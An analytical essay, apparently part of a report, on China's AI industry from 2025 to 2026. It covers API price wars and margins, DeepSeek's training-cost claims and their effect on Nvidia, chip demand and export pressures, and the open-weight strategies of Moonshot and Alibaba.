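Zhipu's accounts are the best evidence on whether developers were selling at a loss. In the first half of 2025 its API business had a gross margin of minus 0.4 per cent, so customers paid slightly less than it cost to serve them. A year later the margin was 24.6 per cent. MiniMax's overall margin was also positive. On average, neither company was selling below its running costs in early 2026, although both lost heavily after research costs.

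Those averages can hide individual products sold at a loss, and they mostly predate the June cuts. They also don't cover Xiaomi or Alibaba, which can subsidise a model from other income. Efficiency alone is unlikely to explain a 99 per cent cut to the price of an existing model. Xiaomi was probably charging far more than its costs before the cut, or less than its costs afterwards.

By August 2026 the price war had reached the United States. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, while Anthropic was offering its new Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Customers from Silicon Valley to Europe had begun switching to cheaper models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Wang's forecast of two separate industries therefore looks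 less accurate for models than for chips, where Meituan could train its largest model on Chinese hardware.

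## DeepSeek and the spread of open-weight models, from January 2025

DeepSeek set off the price war of 2024, but it became world-famous only with R1, which ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) dates to 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and its weights were open to anyone. A week after its release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, a loss that Fortune (2025) put at $589 billion, a stock-market record. On 28 January the SCMP published two articles that Pan had co-written, one on what DeepSeek's success meant for Nvidia and one on DeepSeek itself.

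### The argument about Nvidia

Zhou Xin and Pan explained the investors' reasoning in *What DeepSeek’s Success Means For Nvidia And Costly GPU-driven AI Growth* (2025). DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in two months. The training took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost roughly US$5.5 million, at about US$2 an hour. R1 performed about as well as US models that had cost far more to train. If a good model needs so few chips, developers might buy fewer, and Nvidia would be worth less.

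The arithmetic is right, but it only multiplies chip-hours by an hourly rate, which leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2023 that the company owned more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, about five times as many as the V3 run used. Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought the widely quoted figure of $6 million was probably "not the full picture". The figure was also for V3, not R1, the model that had alarmed investors. Zhou and Pan used "claims" when reporting the number of chips but stated the total cost as fact.

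Zhou and Pan wrote that DeepSeek had "not yet" shown that Nvidia's chips were dispensable. They pointed out that Liang had said in July 2024 that the company's main problem was access to advanced US chips, not money. They also quoted Sun, who took the threat to Nvidia seriously because DeepSeek had cast doubt on the idea that bigger models and more computing produce better results.

Nvidia replied that serving DeepSeek's users would take more of its chips. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but serving a model does differ from training it. A developer trains a model once, whereas every user question takes more computing, so cheap training can lead to heavy use. Fortune made the broader argument, known as the Jevons paradox, that greater efficiency raises total consumption. When a new method cuts the computing needed for a task by 90%, demand for chips still rises if customers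 run more than ten times as many tasks.

Several stock analysts thought the market had overreacted. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon told GBH (2025) that DeepSeek's models were "fantastic, but they aren't miracles", and that other developers were experimenting with the same methods. In another Fortune article, Dan Ives of Wedbush called the fall a "golden buying" opportunity, but another analyst warned that the whole chip industry would suffer if the big technology companies cut their investment plans.

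### A company on holiday

The other article, by Zhou, Pan and Ben Jiang, reported that DeepSeek had gone into "holiday mode" for Lunar New Year while Donald Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman were commenting on its work. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Goes Quiet For Lunar New Year After AI Shock*, which relayed the SCMP's reporting, said DeepSeek's building in Hangzhou was deserted. A security guard said uninvited visitors had been coming for two days, and some had knocked on the door. Most of the other tenants worked in finance, and DeepSeek had no public relations staff.

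These details help explain why the Nvidia article relied on DeepSeek's published figures and on interviews that were at least six months old. Nobody at the company was available to say what the US$5.5 million figure left out, or whether DeepSeek had used Chinese chips. Zhou and Pan called the chip question one of the company's most guarded secrets and mentioned signs that its hardware included Huawei's Ascend chips.

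### What happened to chip demand

Within a month, Chinese companies were rushing to buy the H20, the chip Nvidia then sold in China under US export limits. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, attributed the rush to demand for DeepSeek's models. Open weights made the rush more likely, since a company that runs a downloaded model itself must buy or rent chips.

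Nvidia's results that February are weaker evidence because they covered a quarter that ended on 26 January, the day before the shares fell. Li (2025) reported record data-centre revenue of $35.6 billion for that quarter.

Chinese institutions still wanted Nvidia's chips nearly two years after DeepSeek had supposedly made them less necessary. In November 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarised a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents. Reuters found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (US$3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia says in its filings that it is effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. The total includes projects that are only planned, so it overstates what buyers have received.

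DeepSeek kept making its models more efficient. It said V3.2-Exp, the experimental model behind its September 2025 price cut, was cheaper to train than its predecessors, according to Malay Mail's *China’s DeepSeek releases ‘intermediate’ AI model on route to next generation* (2025). In December it claimed the finished V3.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025).

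Despite the savings, neither models nor budgets shrank. V3 had 671 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. In October 2026 the company was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). That is more than 2,000 times the advertised cost of training V3, though the money will have to pay for much more than one training run. Investors were right in January 2025 that developers could train good models for less, but wrong to expect this to reduce demand for chips.

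### Pan's work after January 2025

Pan's SCMP feed stops on 30 January 2025. By September he was writing for Reuters, where he shared bylines with Goh on *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans* (Goh and Pan, 2025) and a companion piece, *Key products in Huawei's AI chips and computing power roadmap* (Pan and Goh, 2025). The bylines don't give his job title or the date he left the SCMP.

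Both articles are about chips. Huawei had ended years of secrecy by announcing three new generations of Ascend chips, due between 2026 and 2028, and systems that link thousands of them. Omdia analyst Wang Shen told Goh and Pan that Huawei was using its strength in networking to make up for weaker chip manufacturing. People who worked with the hardware at Chinese technology companies still thought Nvidia's chips performed better.

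Goh and Pan also spoke to someone in chip distribution whose company had received an oral order to stop buying from Nvidia. The Financial Times had reported a similar order to China's biggest technology companies. By then the US and Chinese governments were both putting pressure on Nvidia's business in China, for reasons largely unrelated to how many chips it takes to train a model.

Pan seems to have written only one later article on a model developer, a 2026 wire report with Baptista and Wang about DeepSeek's preview of V4, a model for Huawei chips. The report returned to the question that he and Zhou had left open in January 2025. Counterpoint Research called V4 "China's clearest test of non-NVIDIA AI progress". China Services Info reported that DeepSeek's technical paper on V4 listed Huawei's Ascend alongside Nvidia's GPUs in its framework for validating hardware, the first time the company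 had put a Chinese chip on an equal footing in an official document. This shows that DeepSeek checked V4 on Huawei's chips, but not that it trained the model on them.

### Why companies give their models away

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over something that was expensive to make, mostly in exchange for adoption. Programmers can try the model without a contract, adapt it to their own work and publish improvements that the developer can use. Baptista reported in *A year on from DeepSeek shock* that this approach holds down Chinese companies' costs and speeds up development.

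Openness matters particularly to a developer that few foreign customers have heard of. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* places openness, along with performance, among the top factors in users' choice of model. Openness also helps a developer that is short of chips, because users who download the model supply their own computing power. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) discusses open models as part of the Chinese industry's response to limits on computing power.

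The developer earns money from customers who would rather pay for API access than run the model themselves. It can reasonably expect to find such customers because the models are so large. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 20 of them. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts that to ten, which is still far more than most small companies own.

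Other cloud companies do own that many chips, and because they didn't pay to train the model, they can charge less for it than the developer does and still make a profit. So far this competition hasn't wiped out the developers' margins. Zhipu, which also releases weights, was making a gross profit on its API in the first half of 2026. But unlike companies that only host other developers' models, it has to fund research from that profit.

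The developer of an open-weight model may not even get credit for it. In 2026 the US company Cursor launched a programming model called Composer 2, and users discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fortune (2026) reported that a Cursor co-founder admitted it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. Moonshot got very good publicity in Silicon Valley only because users had noticed.

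Developers also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can't correct or switch off the copies on other people's computers, as they could with a closed model. China's content rules don't apply to most of those copies either, since the Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. A US company can retrain a Chinese model to answer questions that the original avoids, or remove safeguards that the developer thought necessary.

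### Moonshot from Kimi K2 to K3

Moonshot has followed this strategy further than most. It released three open-weight models: Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, in July 2025; K2.5 in early 2026; and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, K2 fits on a standard server with eight H200s, while K3 needs two and a half such servers. K3's weights are still free, but far fewer people can run it than K2 without paying someone else for computing.

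K3 came out just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also launched an international body for AI cooperation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argued that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would gain little support unless people abroad wanted to use its models. According to an essay on Fudan University's website, K3 also revived a fierce debate in Washington about the security risks of open models.

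The headline of O'Brien (2026), *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, called K3 "just as good and half the price". But a model that charges half as much per token costs the same to use if it needs twice as many tokens to solve a problem, and reasoning models differ a great deal in how many they use.

"Just as good" was too generous by November, at least, when K3 ranked first among Chinese models on Arena but far from the top overall. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came out three months after K3, so the November ranking doesn't show how close K3 was to the top in July. Users' votes also don't show whether a model can finish a long programming job of the kind Cursor sells.

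### Alibaba closes its best models

Alibaba built its reputation abroad on open models. ChinaTalk described Qwen as "powering Silicon Valley's startup gold rush" by the end of 2025. The Qwen3 series started with models of 600 million to 235 billion parameters, the smallest of which can run on a phone. But Alibaba kept its largest models, sold under the name Max, for its own services. When it released Qwen3-Max-Thinking in early 2026, TrendForce reported that some users were disappointed they couldn't download it. Alibaba said its internal tests showed performance "comparable" to leading models from Anthropic and Google on 19 benchmarks.

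Qwen3.7-Max was closed too. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranked it among the best models built in China and noted that Alibaba had withheld the weights of all its top Qwen models since late 2025. Alibaba can sell a closed model through its cloud business and popular app, and its smaller open models already bring in developers. Moonshot has much less to sell apart from Kimi, so it depends more on the attention a large open release attracts.

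K3 put pressure on this arrangement. Two days after Moonshot unveiled it, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and claimed it was second in the world, behind a model from Anthropic, according to Financial News (2026). Alibaba also promised to open Qwen3.8. The timing suggests that it didn't want to leave the largest open models to Moonshot, though as an investor in Moonshot it also gains something from K3's success.

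Alibaba itself made the claim to second place, as Baidu had made the claims for Ernie. Arena's November ranking does not support Alibaba's claim, because no Qwen model ranked above K3. Once the weights are out, any laboratory with enough chips can test the model without relying on Alibaba's API or choice of benchmarks.
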